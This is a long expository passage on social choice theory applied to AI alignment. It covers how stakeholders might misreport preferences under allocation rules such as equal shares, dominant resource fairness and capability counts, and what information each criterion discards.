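She gains nothing by lying if the developer spends leftover money on whatever else it can cover. With honest ballots, funding *c* leaves 3 of the budget unspent, which covers *a* but not *b*, so she gets *a* anyway. A developer has good reason to add this step, because the method of equal shares often leaves much of the budget unspent.

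The lie can also make her lose *c* in the share-based variant by Maly and colleagues. Once she hides her support, *b* and *c* are tied and have two supporters each, so even a tie-break by popularity doesn't separate them. If *b* goes first, the other two spend everything on it and nobody pays for *c*, so she has only exchanged *c* for *a*.

However she votes, the rule never spends more than her share of the budget, 2, on her behalf, whereas under maximin A could take nearly all of B's effort by understating her satisfaction enough. This doesn't limit her benefit, though, because the money she saves could complete a large project that other people have mostly paid for.

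The developer can't detect free-riders from their ballots. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2022) points out that someone who leaves an option unapproved may oppose it or be indifferent to it. A free-rider's ballot looks the same as an honest ballot from either kind of voter.

### Why proportional rules can't prevent it

A cleverer rule wouldn't solve the problem. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, considers rules that choose a fixed number $k$ of candidates from the approval ballots of $n$ voters. He shows that no such rule can guarantee all of the following:

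1. If at least $n/k$ voters approve one candidate and nothing else, and no one else approves that candidate, then the candidate wins.
2. A candidate whom nobody approves doesn't win.
3. No voter can drop candidates from her ballot and, as a result, keep all the winners she likes and gain another.

These conditions are weak. The first protects only groups with a single, undisputed wish, and the third covers people who hide support but not people who invent it. Peters wrote the conditions as a logical formula for a small election and used a program to search for a rule that met them. No such rule existed, and he extracted a proof of this that people can check, then extended it to larger elections. Three readers later found a gap in the published version, and he added the second condition to close it.

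One of the rules this result covers is proportional approval voting, in which each voter adds 1 to a group's score for the first member she approves, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on. Suppose five voters choose three winners. Three of them approve *a*, *b* and *c*, and two approve *a*, *b* and *d*. The rule picks *a*, *b* and *c*, which scores 8.5, while *a*, *b* and *d* would score 8.2. If one of the last two voters claims to approve only *d*, the scores become 7.0 and 7.3, so *d* replaces *c* and she gets all three candidates she likes.

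The rule that picks the three most popular candidates is strategyproof, but it isn't proportional. If five voters approve *a*, *b* and *c* while four approve only *d*, those four get nothing.

Choosing behaviours for a model is the same problem if every behaviour has equal cost and the developer spends the whole budget. Extended justified share, the guarantee for groups large enough to fund what they want, then implies the first of Peters's conditions. A developer who offers that guarantee and funds only behaviours that somebody wants will therefore face free-riding on some ballots, whichever rule they use.

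### Needs that come in fixed proportions

Stakeholders can have less opportunity to manipulate the outcome when resources are divided among personalised systems. Ghodsi and colleagues proposed dominant resource fairness in 2011 for computing clusters, where each user's tasks need processors and memory in fixed proportions. A user's dominant resource is the one for which each task takes up the largest fraction of the total supply. The rule gives all users the same fraction of their dominant resources and makes that fraction as large as possible.

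In the standard example, which Bei, Li and Luo (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, also use, a system has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory:

| | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Needs per task | 1 processor, 4 GB | 3 processors, 1 GB |
| Dominant resource | Memory (2/9 of the supply) | Processors (1/3 of the supply) |
| Receives | 3 processors, 12 GB | 6 processors, 2 GB |
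| Tasks completed | 3 | 2 |

Both get two thirds of their dominant resource, and the processors run out. If $d_{ir}$ is what user $i$ needs of resource $r$ relative to her dominant resource, with both measured as fractions of the supply, the common fraction is

$$x=\frac{1}{\max_r\sum_i d_{ir}}.$$

E's relative needs are ½ for processors and 1 for memory, and F's are 1 and ⅙. The processor needs have the larger sum, 1.5, so $x$ is ⅔.

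F can't gain by lying about his needs. If he claims 6 GB per task, for example, the common fraction falls to one half, and he gets enough processors for only 1.5 tasks. More generally, no user ever gets more than the common fraction of any resource, so a lie that lowers that fraction or leaves it unchanged gets F no more of his dominant resource than before. A lie that raises the fraction gives everyone else more of every resource, which leaves F less of the resource that had run out, and he needs that one too.

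This works because F can't use memory in place of processors. Personalised training may be similar, since each labelled example takes a roughly fixed amount of computation. The rule also doesn't compensate for expensive tastes. If F's tasks needed three times as much of both resources, he would get the same 6 processors and 2 GB and finish fewer tasks.

The protection fails when the developer can only hand out resources in whole tasks. Metin (2025), in *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness*, gives a counterexample in which two users have identical tasks and share enough resources for four of them. If both are honest, each gets enough for two tasks. If one claims that her task needs three times as much as it does, the rule gives each user enough for one task of the size they reported. She can then run three real tasks, while the other user can run one. The original proof assumes that tasks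 are divisible. A cap on task size would limit this lie, but Metin points out that it would also exclude people whose tasks really do exceed the cap. A developer who pays only for complete training runs would have the same problem.

### The price of strategyproofness

Dominant resource fairness can be wasteful. *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Lou and Luo, 2026) gives an example with two resources and three users. The first two users mainly need resource 1, plus 2/5 and 1/5 as much of resource 2, respectively. The third mainly needs resource 2, plus 1/5 as much of resource 1. Dominant resource fairness gives each user 5/11 of the resource they mainly need, and these shares sum to 1.36. Shares of 0.33, 0.51 and 0.76 are also possible, for a total of 1.61. This division is also envy-free, and everyone does at least as well as under an equal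 split.

Bei and colleagues propose a way to measure how much of such waste comes from requiring that no one can gain by lying. For a given rule, they divide the highest total that any fair division can reach by the total that the rule reaches, and take the worst case. A division is fair if it is envy-free and at least as good for everyone as an equal split. The price of strategyproofness is the lowest worst-case ratio that any fair, efficient and strategyproof rule can achieve.

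| Number of resources | Price according to Bei and colleagues | Price according to Lou and Luo |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | At most about 1.27 with many users | At most $1+1/n$ for $n$ users |
| 3 | Between 2 and 3 | 3 |
| $m\ge 4$ | $m$ | $m$ |

With two resources and 100 users, ensuring honesty need not reduce the total by more than about 1%. Lou and Luo achieve this with a new rule that starts from the best fair division and adjusts it just enough that no one can gain by misreporting. They also prove that the loss can't shrink much faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of users.

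With three or more resources, no strategyproof rule that gives everyone at least the value of an equal split has a better worst-case guarantee than dominant resource fairness, even if the rule allows envy or uses lotteries. A developer who divides computation, human labels and reviewers' time already has three resources. Typical losses may be much smaller than the worst case, though. The totals also treat equal fractions of different people's dominant resources as equally valuable, which is a convention rather than a finding about their satisfaction.

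### Lies in a market with equal budgets

People who can trade one resource for another need a different rule, such as the market in which everyone has the same number of tokens. The market isn't strategyproof, but researchers have found limits on what people can gain by lying in it. The measure is the incentive ratio, which divides a person's satisfaction after her best lie by her satisfaction when she is honest, and takes the largest value over all possible situations. Polak (2018), in *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies*, reports the limits that earlier papers established for markets with fixed budgets:

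| How satisfaction depends on resources | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|
| It adds up across resources, as for A and B | A factor of 2 |
| The person needs resources in fixed proportions | A factor of 2 |
| It is a weighted geometric mean of the amounts | A factor of $e^{1/e}\approx 1.44$ |

A and B, whose satisfactions are $2f+t$ and $f+2t$, buy accuracy and tone effort in this market. If A is honest, she gets all 12 units of accuracy, worth 24 to her. If she claims to like tone 1.5 times as much as accuracy, tone costs 1.5 times as much, so she can buy all the accuracy with 80% of her tokens and 2 units of tone with the rest. Her true satisfaction is then 26. By claiming nearly B's taste, she can get almost 3 units of tone and a satisfaction of almost 27, about 12% more than if she were honest. Her best lie under resource equivalents brings her about the same.

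B gets less tone, but he still doesn't envy her and still does at least as well as under an equal split. An honest person keeps both guarantees whatever others report.

When stakeholders need resources in fixed proportions, a developer can choose between this market, where a stakeholder may double their satisfaction by lying, and dominant resource fairness, where lying never helps.

The limits hold only if budgets are fixed. In an exchange economy, people bring goods instead of tokens, and each person's budget is the market value of what she brought, so a lie can raise her own budget or wipe out someone else's. In Polak's example, one person owns all of the first good and wants both goods equally. The other owns all of the second good and puts only 2% of her weight on the first. If the first person is honest, she ends up with half of her own good and 2% of the other, a satisfaction of 0.1.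 If she claims to want only her own good, the second good becomes worthless and its owner has no budget. The liar can then end up with everything, a satisfaction of 1. The gain grows without limit as the second person's weight on the first good shrinks toward zero.

This outcome is extreme. If everyone owns at least a little of each good, and each good is wanted by someone, the gain from lying for this type of preference is at most a factor equal to the number of goods. In Polak's example with three goods, the gain is about 1.5, which exceeds the limit of 1.44 for fixed budgets. The distinction would matter to organisations that pool their data and computing power to train a system, because they would have more reason to lie if their influence depended on the market value of their contributions than if they all received the same number of tokens.

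Without a market, envy-freeness doesn't determine what stakeholders can gain by lying. Any model that everyone shares is envy-free, so their gains depend entirely on how the developer chooses among models.

### Feigned inability and a longer list of goals

Capability measures don't use ratings, but Heitzig and Potham's formula suggests two ways stakeholders could still manipulate them. Neither inference rests on experimental evidence.

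The first way to manipulate the criteria is to pretend to be unable to do something. Suppose A shares 12 units with B, who needs three times as much effort as A to reach any goal. A gets 4.4 units if she is truthful, but 6 if she convinces the developer that she needs as much effort as B. With $\xi=1$, the formula is a power mean with $p=-1$, so she gains as much as she would by understating her satisfaction by the same factor under that exponent.

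The lie also works in a shared model. Suppose ten people have the same 19 goals within reach, and the developer can add either metrical verse, which gives each of them one more goal, or detailed step-by-step guidance, which none of them needs. Verse is the better choice. But if one of them pretends that nine of her goals are out of reach without the guidance, $P$ would be 0.89 with verse and 0.93 with guidance, the same as for the blind user. The developer then adds the guidance, which is only a convenience to her, and the other nine go without verse.

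A developer can test what people are able to do, but not how satisfied they feel. Someone who wants to appear less able has to fail those tests convincingly, and probably has to keep failing in daily use if the system learns from her behaviour. Pretending may also get her a worse system. Suppose she is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other given option. If she pretends to be only 5 times as likely, the menu that appears best for her shrinks from about 19 options to 4. Strict tests also burden people who really can't do something, because they have to prove it.

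The second way to cheat is to influence the list of goals. In the group of ten with one blind person, lovers of verse need only persuade the developer to list rhymed and unrhymed verse separately. $P$ is then 0.97 with verse and still 0.93 with image descriptions. The blind user's allies could respond by splitting her nine goals into eighteen, which would put image descriptions ahead again, at 1.49 to 1.38. The formula sets no limit on such splitting, and people who know how the list works have an advantage.

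Nobody in this contest has to say anything false, since rhymed and unrhymed verse really are different, so testing people's abilities would not help. Fixing the list in advance, as Nussbaum does, prevents lobbying once the list exists. If people vote on the list, as they might under Lundgard's democratic process, and at least three lists could win, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to that vote.

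### Gains and limits by criterion

| Criterion | Profitable lie | Known limit on the gain | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin over reported satisfaction | Understate satisfaction, or claim to dislike a feature that others want | None; with divided effort, a liar can take almost everything | The developer can't check the reports |
| Ordinary mean of reported satisfaction | Exaggerate | None; one liar can reduce total satisfaction to almost zero | No lie pays if people only approve options and each decision is separate |
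| Median of feature weights | Exploit errors in the estimates | Halves with four times as many comparisons | Satisfaction is a weighted sum of features that the developer can set independently |
| Equal shares | Hide support for a popular behaviour | The liar's payments never exceed her equal portion of the budget | Others must still fund the behaviour, and leftover money must not have covered what she gains |
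| Resource equivalents | Misstate trade-offs | Honest people keep at least the value of an equal split | Resources are divisible, and the total is the standard bundle |
| Envy-freeness through a market | Claim to want what others want | A factor of 2, or about 1.44 for weighted geometric means | Everyone has a fixed budget; the limits fail if people trade their own goods |
| Dominant resource fairness | None, or inflated needs if tasks are indivisible | No gain if tasks are divisible | People need resources in fixed proportions |
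| Number of attainable goals | Feign inability, or lobby for a more detailed list | None in the formula | Tests can expose feigned inability but don't prevent lobbying |

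## What can people no longer express under each criterion?

Stakeholders can't affect the outcome by reporting information the developer never uses, whether the report is true or false. Using the median of people's feature weights, for example, limits the effect of exaggeration but also discards a blind labeller's strong wish for image descriptions. A developer therefore has to weigh how well a criterion resists false reports against how much it lets people express.

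### What each criterion uses

Economists call a list of everyone's preferences a profile. One criterion is less expressive than another if it forces the developer to treat more pairs of different profiles alike. This definition extends Berdoz and Wattenhofer's condition that a rule for combining satisfaction must rank outcomes the same way for any two profiles the developer can't distinguish with what it can measure and compare. Envy-freeness excludes outcomes but doesn't rank them, so two profiles count as alike under it if it permits the same outcomes for both.

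Suppose a developer asks one person about three possible behaviours. If she rates each from 0 to 10 in whole numbers, she can give 1,331 different answers. If she ranks them, with ties allowed, she can give 13, and an approval ballot allows 8. A developer who only counts attainable goals doesn't ask her at all. These numbers are a rough guide to what she can express, because two people who rank the behaviours in the same order may draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable in different places, which an approval ballot records and a ranking does not.

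| Criterion | What it uses | What makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reported satisfaction | How satisfied each person is with each outcome, on a common scale | Why they are satisfied, and what it took |
| Equal shares | Which behaviours each person approves, and what those behaviours cost | How much anyone wants a behaviour |
| Resource equivalents | How each person trades one resource for another | How strongly people feel about their bundles |
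| Envy-freeness | Whether anyone prefers another person's bundle to their own | How well their own bundle serves them |
| Number of attainable goals | What each person could attain from a list of possible goals | Which of those goals anyone wants |

A measure of how well off people are has to use at least some information that one might prefer to avoid, as Fleurbaey (2006) shows in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*. He considers three conditions:

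1. **Respect for preferences.** A person is equally well off with any two bundles between which she is indifferent.
2. **Current satisfaction only.** The only thing that matters about a person's satisfaction is its level with the bundle she has.
3. **Rankings only.** How she ranks bundles matters, but the numbers attached to them don't.

A measure that respects preferences, uses current satisfaction and depends only on rankings must treat everyone who has anything at all as equally well off. The first two conditions imply that any two people with a satisfaction of 6 are equally well off, whatever they have. Under the third, the developer may rescale someone's satisfaction from 2 to 6 without changing how well off that person is, so they are as well off as the other two.

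Any useful measure has to give up one of these conditions. Satisfaction scores use information beyond people's rankings. Counting units of effort or attainable goals fails to respect people's preferences, which Fleurbaey calls perfectionism. Resource equivalents depend on both current satisfaction and how a person would compare her bundle with fractions of the total.

### Cases that come out the same

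A woman who has gone blind and needs image descriptions submits the same approval ballot as a man who would like them for his holiday photos. Training a model to describe images takes the same number of examples in both cases, so her urgent need and his luxury count the same under equal shares. An approval ballot also can't show that someone would give up everything else on it for one behaviour.

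Resource equivalents let people express how they trade one thing off against another, but not how much they have at stake. A's satisfaction from $f$ units of effort on accuracy and $t$ units on tone is $2f+t$. Someone whose satisfaction is $100(2f+t)$, perhaps because she will lose her job if the system serves her badly, has the same resource equivalent as A for every bundle.

Under envy-freeness, giving A and B 6 units of effort each is no better than giving them nothing, since neither prefers the other's bundle in either case. A shared model is always envy-free, so nothing people report about their preferences can rule a model out.

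A count of attainable goals stays the same if a person loses the one goal she cherishes and gains another. Suppose a model lets her do five things, including writing to her grandmother in the only language her grandmother reads. If an update removes that language and adds barcode design, she can still do five things, so her score is unchanged.

Satisfaction scores also hide differences. A blind user who can't use half of the system and a gloomy labeller who can use all of it may both report 4 out of 10, and maximin would give them the same priority.

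### Outcomes that everyone would reject

Ignoring some of what people want can produce a result that none of them wants. Suppose ten poets share a model and the developer has two versions to choose from. The verse version lets each poet attain one goal, writing metrical verse, which is the only thing any of them wants. The office version can't write verse but lets each of them attain two goals that nobody wants, sorting invoices and formatting spreadsheets. Heitzig and Potham's formula for everyone's power, with $\xi=1$ and every goal certain, gives

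$$P_{\text{verse}}=-\log_2(10\times 1)=-3.32,\qquad P_{\text{office}}=-\log_2\left(10\times\tfrac12\right)=-2.32.$$

The office version scores one bit higher, although all ten poets prefer the verse version. This violates the Pareto principle, which requires one outcome to rank above another if everyone prefers it. One could defend the count on the grounds that tastes change and the poets may later need to sort invoices. That is a good reason to keep options open when the developer doesn't know what people want, but it is less convincing when all ten poets have stated their preference and continue to state it.

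Fair shares can produce the same conflict. Suppose two people share a budget of 2 units and both approve of two behaviours, one that uses 2 units and one that uses 1. Each person's fair share is 1 unit, and only the first behaviour provides it. If both people prefer the second behaviour, giving each a fair share still requires choosing the first. Envy-freeness conflicts with the Pareto principle if the developer always ranks envy-free divisions above others. Giving A and B 1 unit each and wasting the other 10 would then rank above giving A 5 and B 7, although both would be better off with the larger amounts.

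Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, prove that such conflicts are unavoidable for a large class of measures. They call a measure non-welfarist if it depends on anything besides people's satisfaction, which they call utility. The theorem mainly assumes that the measure assigns a single number to every complete description of the world, and that this number changes continuously with the amount of at least one good that everyone wants more of.

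A non-welfarist measure must give different scores, such as 1.0 and 0.9, to some pair of outcomes that leave everyone equally satisfied. If the outcome that scored 0.9 also included a tiny amount of something everyone wants, such as slightly faster answers, everyone would prefer it. But a small enough addition would change its score only slightly, perhaps to 0.95, so the outcome that nobody prefers would still score higher. The theorem doesn't establish how often a developer would meet such a case.

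In a comment with the same title, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accept the theorem but argue that it covers fewer measures than the title suggests. The theorem applies to one society with one profile. In social choice theory, a welfarist rule must also combine satisfaction in the same way for every profile, and the theorem doesn't show that breaking this requirement leads to a conflict.

Resource equivalents benefit from this gap. With 12 units of each kind of effort, A and B both value the total at 36, so maximin ranks divisions by

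$$\min\left\{\frac{u_A}{36},\,\frac{u_B}{36}\right\}.$$

For any fixed tastes, the formula depends only on the two people's satisfaction and rises whenever both gain, so it can never go against their unanimous preference. The formula does change when their tastes change. If A came to value accuracy three times as much as tone, the total would be worth 48 to her, and the formula would divide $u_A$ by 48 instead.

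Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree with this in their reply but think it irrelevant to their purpose. They were concerned with principles that apply within a single society and consider more than satisfaction, such as rewarding merit, making the punishment fit the crime, or judging policies by people's capabilities instead of their utilities. The theorem therefore counts against the number of attainable goals much more than against resource equivalents. Their conclusion also holds only for someone who endorses the Pareto principle. A defender of capabilities can answer that unanimous preferences deserve less weight when everyone has adapted to having little.

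Berdoz and Wattenhofer rely on a related result about rules that work for every profile, follow unanimous preferences, and rank any two outcomes using only people's satisfaction with those two. Under such a rule, any other information can only break ties. They give an AI agent's judgement as an example of such information, and find this limit on it reassuring. A developer who wants resources or abilities to do more than break ties has to drop one of the three conditions. Using resource equivalents means dropping the restriction to the two outcomes, and counting attainable goals means dropping unanimity.

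### Having more of everything

It seems obvious that someone with more of everything is better off. Fleurbaey proves that this idea conflicts with respect for people's own preferences as soon as those preferences differ. With A's satisfaction of $2f+t$ and B's of $f+2t$, four plausible judgements go round in a circle:

- A is better off with 9 units of accuracy and 1 of tone than with 2 of accuracy and 10 of tone, because she prefers them.
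- A with 2 and 10 is better off than B with 1 and 9, because she has more of both.
- B is better off with 1 and 9 than with 10 and 2, because he prefers them.
- B with 10 and 2 is better off than A with 9 and 1, because he has more of both.

A with 9 and 1 would then be better off than herself. This contradiction arises because a person can have a lot of what she cares little about. Fleurbaey's compromise, the method of resource equivalents, compares people by quantity only along a single line of bundles, such as fractions of the total, and uses each person's own preferences to place every other bundle on that line.

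Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, had found a similar conflict between the Pareto principle and equality across several goods. Their equality principle favours a transfer from someone who has more of every good to someone who has less, provided that the giver doesn't end up with less than the receiver. Suppose the developer can afford either 20 units of accuracy and 8 of tone, or 8 of accuracy and 20 of tone:

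| Division | A's accuracy and tone | B's accuracy and tone | A's satisfaction | B's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 and 1 | 11 and 7 | 19 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 3 | 7 and 11 | 1 and 9 | 25 | 19 |
| 4 | 4 and 10 | 4 and 10 | 18 | 24 |

Division 2 equalises Division 1, and Division 4 equalises Division 3, so the equality principle ranks 2 above 1 and 4 above 3. But both people prefer 1 to 4 and 3 to 2. Combining the principle with these shared preferences produces a cycle in which 2 ranks above 1, 1 above 4, 4 above 3, and 3 above 2.

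Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that this conflict arises whenever at least two people have different preferences. Giving one principle priority, and using the other only where the first doesn't rank the options, still leaves a circular ranking. If the total of each good is fixed, the conflict disappears for two people but remains for three or more.

Resource equivalents avoid the circle by rejecting the equalising transfers. If the standard bundle contains equal amounts of both kinds of effort, the lowest resource equivalent is 6.3 units of each kind in Divisions 1 and 3 and 6.0 in Divisions 2 and 4. Maximin therefore favours Divisions 1 and 3, in which one person has more of everything. Someone who thinks equal resources means equal quantities will find that hard to accept.

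Fleurbaey extends his result to sets of options, which are closer to capabilities. He grants that a badly composed set does less harm than a badly composed bundle, since a person with a large set can choose from it, but he asks why people should have no say in which options they get. The same question applies to the ten poets and their invoices.

### Is the lost information worth having?

Losing this information counts against the replacements only if it was meaningful in the first place. Rawls, whom Fleurbaey quotes, thought that citizens' ideas of a good life are incommensurable, and that finding a fair index of resources is a moral and practical problem, not a matter of measuring something in people's minds. If he is right, a developer who stops comparing the intensity of A's preferences with that of B's loses only numbers that had no common meaning.

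Information about preferences may also be unreliable, or wrong to use. Fleurbaey and Trannoy think that criteria based only on bundles still have a role in both cases. In countries without a market for postgraduate education, nobody has good information about how people would trade it against other goods. Black markets for kidneys reveal the price poor people would accept, but few of us would want that to guide policy. Likewise, a developer might learn that poorer users would give up their privacy for a small discount, and still refuse to train on that preference.

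Dworkin objects that strong feelings alone don't entitle anyone to more, which suggests that how strongly people feel should sometimes make no difference, even when they report it accurately. Jill's high standards, for example, gave her no claim on Jack's resources. But strong feelings are sometimes evidence of need, as when a blind user pleads for image descriptions, and a criterion that always ignores how strongly people feel ignores this evidence too.

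In return, the developer gets numbers that outsiders can check. Lundgard asks whether a measure of justice is sensitive to differences between people and their circumstances, and whether the public can understand and verify it. An auditor can count the training examples a developer devoted to a behaviour but can't inspect anyone's satisfaction. Resource equivalents are harder to verify than these counts because they depend on trade-offs that are as private as satisfaction.

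*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general critique of preference-based training. It rejects the assumption underlying RLHF that people choose as if maximising a utility function with some random noise. People's errors often depend systematically on how a question is framed or which number they heard first. Choices also reveal preferences only if the developer assumes something about these errors. In principle, the same behaviour could come from someone who wants an outcome and pursues it successfully or from someone who tries to avoid that outcome and consistently fails.

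Some people also have no complete ranking to report. They may value both a career and a family without being able to say how much of one would make up for losing some of the other. A reward model has to assign numbers anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning rewards from feedback suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. Adding up such numbers across people may not reflect what is valuable, what benefits people or what they would find acceptable.

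This critique also applies to the alternatives to reported satisfaction, though to different degrees. A resource equivalent requires a person to name the fraction of the total resources that is exactly as good as her bundle. If her values are incommensurable, she may only be able to say that the fraction is between 50% and 70%. When two stakeholders can each give only a range, the developer often can't tell who is worse off. Approval ballots require less of people, and counting attainable goals requires no such comparison, but only because it ignores preferences altogether.

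Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead train systems to follow norms suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those norms. They expect many systems with different norms rather than one trained on everyone's combined preferences. People could then object to a rule and explain why, which they can't do with a rating. It is less clear what happens when the negotiation fails.

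*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences mix values with impulses, social pressure and addiction. A person who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or afraid of what others think. Preferences also leave out reasons. If one group ranks free speech above moderation and another does the reverse, the rankings look like a difference in taste, although each group may have arguments that could persuade the other.

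Edelman and colleagues propose instead what they call thick models of value. These give values an explicit structure that records what each value is for and how it relates to others, and they separate values from tastes, fads and addictions. For example, an assistant asked for health advice might find out that the user wants energy and joy, not the longest possible life. Plain written principles lack this structure, they argue, because a text can contain anything from a considered value to a slogan.

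Thick models would distinguish the blind woman from the man with the holiday photos, whose approval ballots are identical, by recording why each of them wants image descriptions. But they also bring back the dispute between Dworkin and Cohen. The lover of verse would have to show that verse is one of her values and not merely a taste, and somebody would have to judge whether she had succeeded. People could also gain from a new kind of lie, inventing respectable reasons for what they already wanted. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

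### Combining criteria

A developer can also restore some of the missing information by combining criteria. For the ten poets, the simplest fix is to let each person name one goal that gets extra weight $w$. Each poet then counts as having $w$ goals with the verse version and 2 with the office version, so the verse version wins if $w$ is above 2. This raises the number of unwanted goals needed to outweigh a cherished one but doesn't remove the problem, because at $w=10$ a version with eleven unwanted goals would still beat the verse version.

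The extra weight also gives people a new reason to lie. Someone whose favourite goal is already secure gains nothing by naming it. If she most wants the model to explain code, which it already does well, she can name verse instead and make the developer more likely to add it.

Equal budgets of influence restore intensity in a different way. Each person gets the same number of points and spreads them over the disputed behaviours according to how much each one matters to her. A and B disagreed about four behaviours, and their values for each happened to add up to 20. If both have 20 points and spread them honestly, the result is:

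| | A's points | B's points | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| Length of answers | 4 | 2 | A |
| When to refuse | 2 | 5 | B |
| Citing sources | 2 | 1 | A |

People can now express that tone matters more to them than sources do. Everyone has 20 points, so they still can't express that the model as a whole matters more to them than it does to someone else, and nobody can gain by claiming to care intensely about everything.

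They can gain by moving points to where the points can change the result. B loses on length and sources anyway, so he can move his 3 points from those to tone and win it by 15 to 12. If a coin toss would otherwise settle the tie on tone, his satisfaction rises from an expected 11 to 17, and A's falls from an expected 12 to 6. If A foresees this, she can leave 1 point each on length and sources and put 18 on tone. Both then report something other than what they want, and the result depends on who better guesses what the other will report.

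The original method of equal shares also combines equal budgets with intensity, because a behaviour's supporters pay for it in proportion to the satisfaction they report. Suppose a behaviour costs 4 and its two supporters report satisfactions of 3 and 1, so they pay 3 and 1. If the keener supporter reports only 1, they pay 2 each, and she has one more unit of her budget left for other behaviours. Understating her satisfaction therefore helps her again, but it is risky. The behaviour now costs 2 per unit of reported satisfaction instead of 1, so the method may fund something else before it.

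A third combination guarantees everyone certain abilities and counts satisfaction only above that floor. Suppose A shares 12 units with a blind user, G. Reaching the floor takes 1 unit for A and 3 for G, and after that each unit adds 1 to the satisfaction of whoever receives it. Maximin divides the remaining 8 units:

| | A's units | G's units |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 5 | 7 |
| A reports a third of her satisfaction above the floor | 7 | 5 |
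| A pretends that she needs 3 units to reach the floor | 6 | 6 |

The floor protects G's urgent need without relying on her report of how strongly she feels, and the units above it can be divided according to what people want. Both of A's lies still work, but G keeps at least 3 units however far A understates her satisfaction. Maximin without a floor would let A take almost everything.

A strict floor can still go against a unanimous preference. G may care so much about poetry that she would rather have all 12 units spent on it than have any image described. If A agrees, the floor prevents what both want. The developer could let G waive the floor, but a person who has learned to expect little may waive a guarantee she would have valued. It would be safer to let her first try a version that describes images well.
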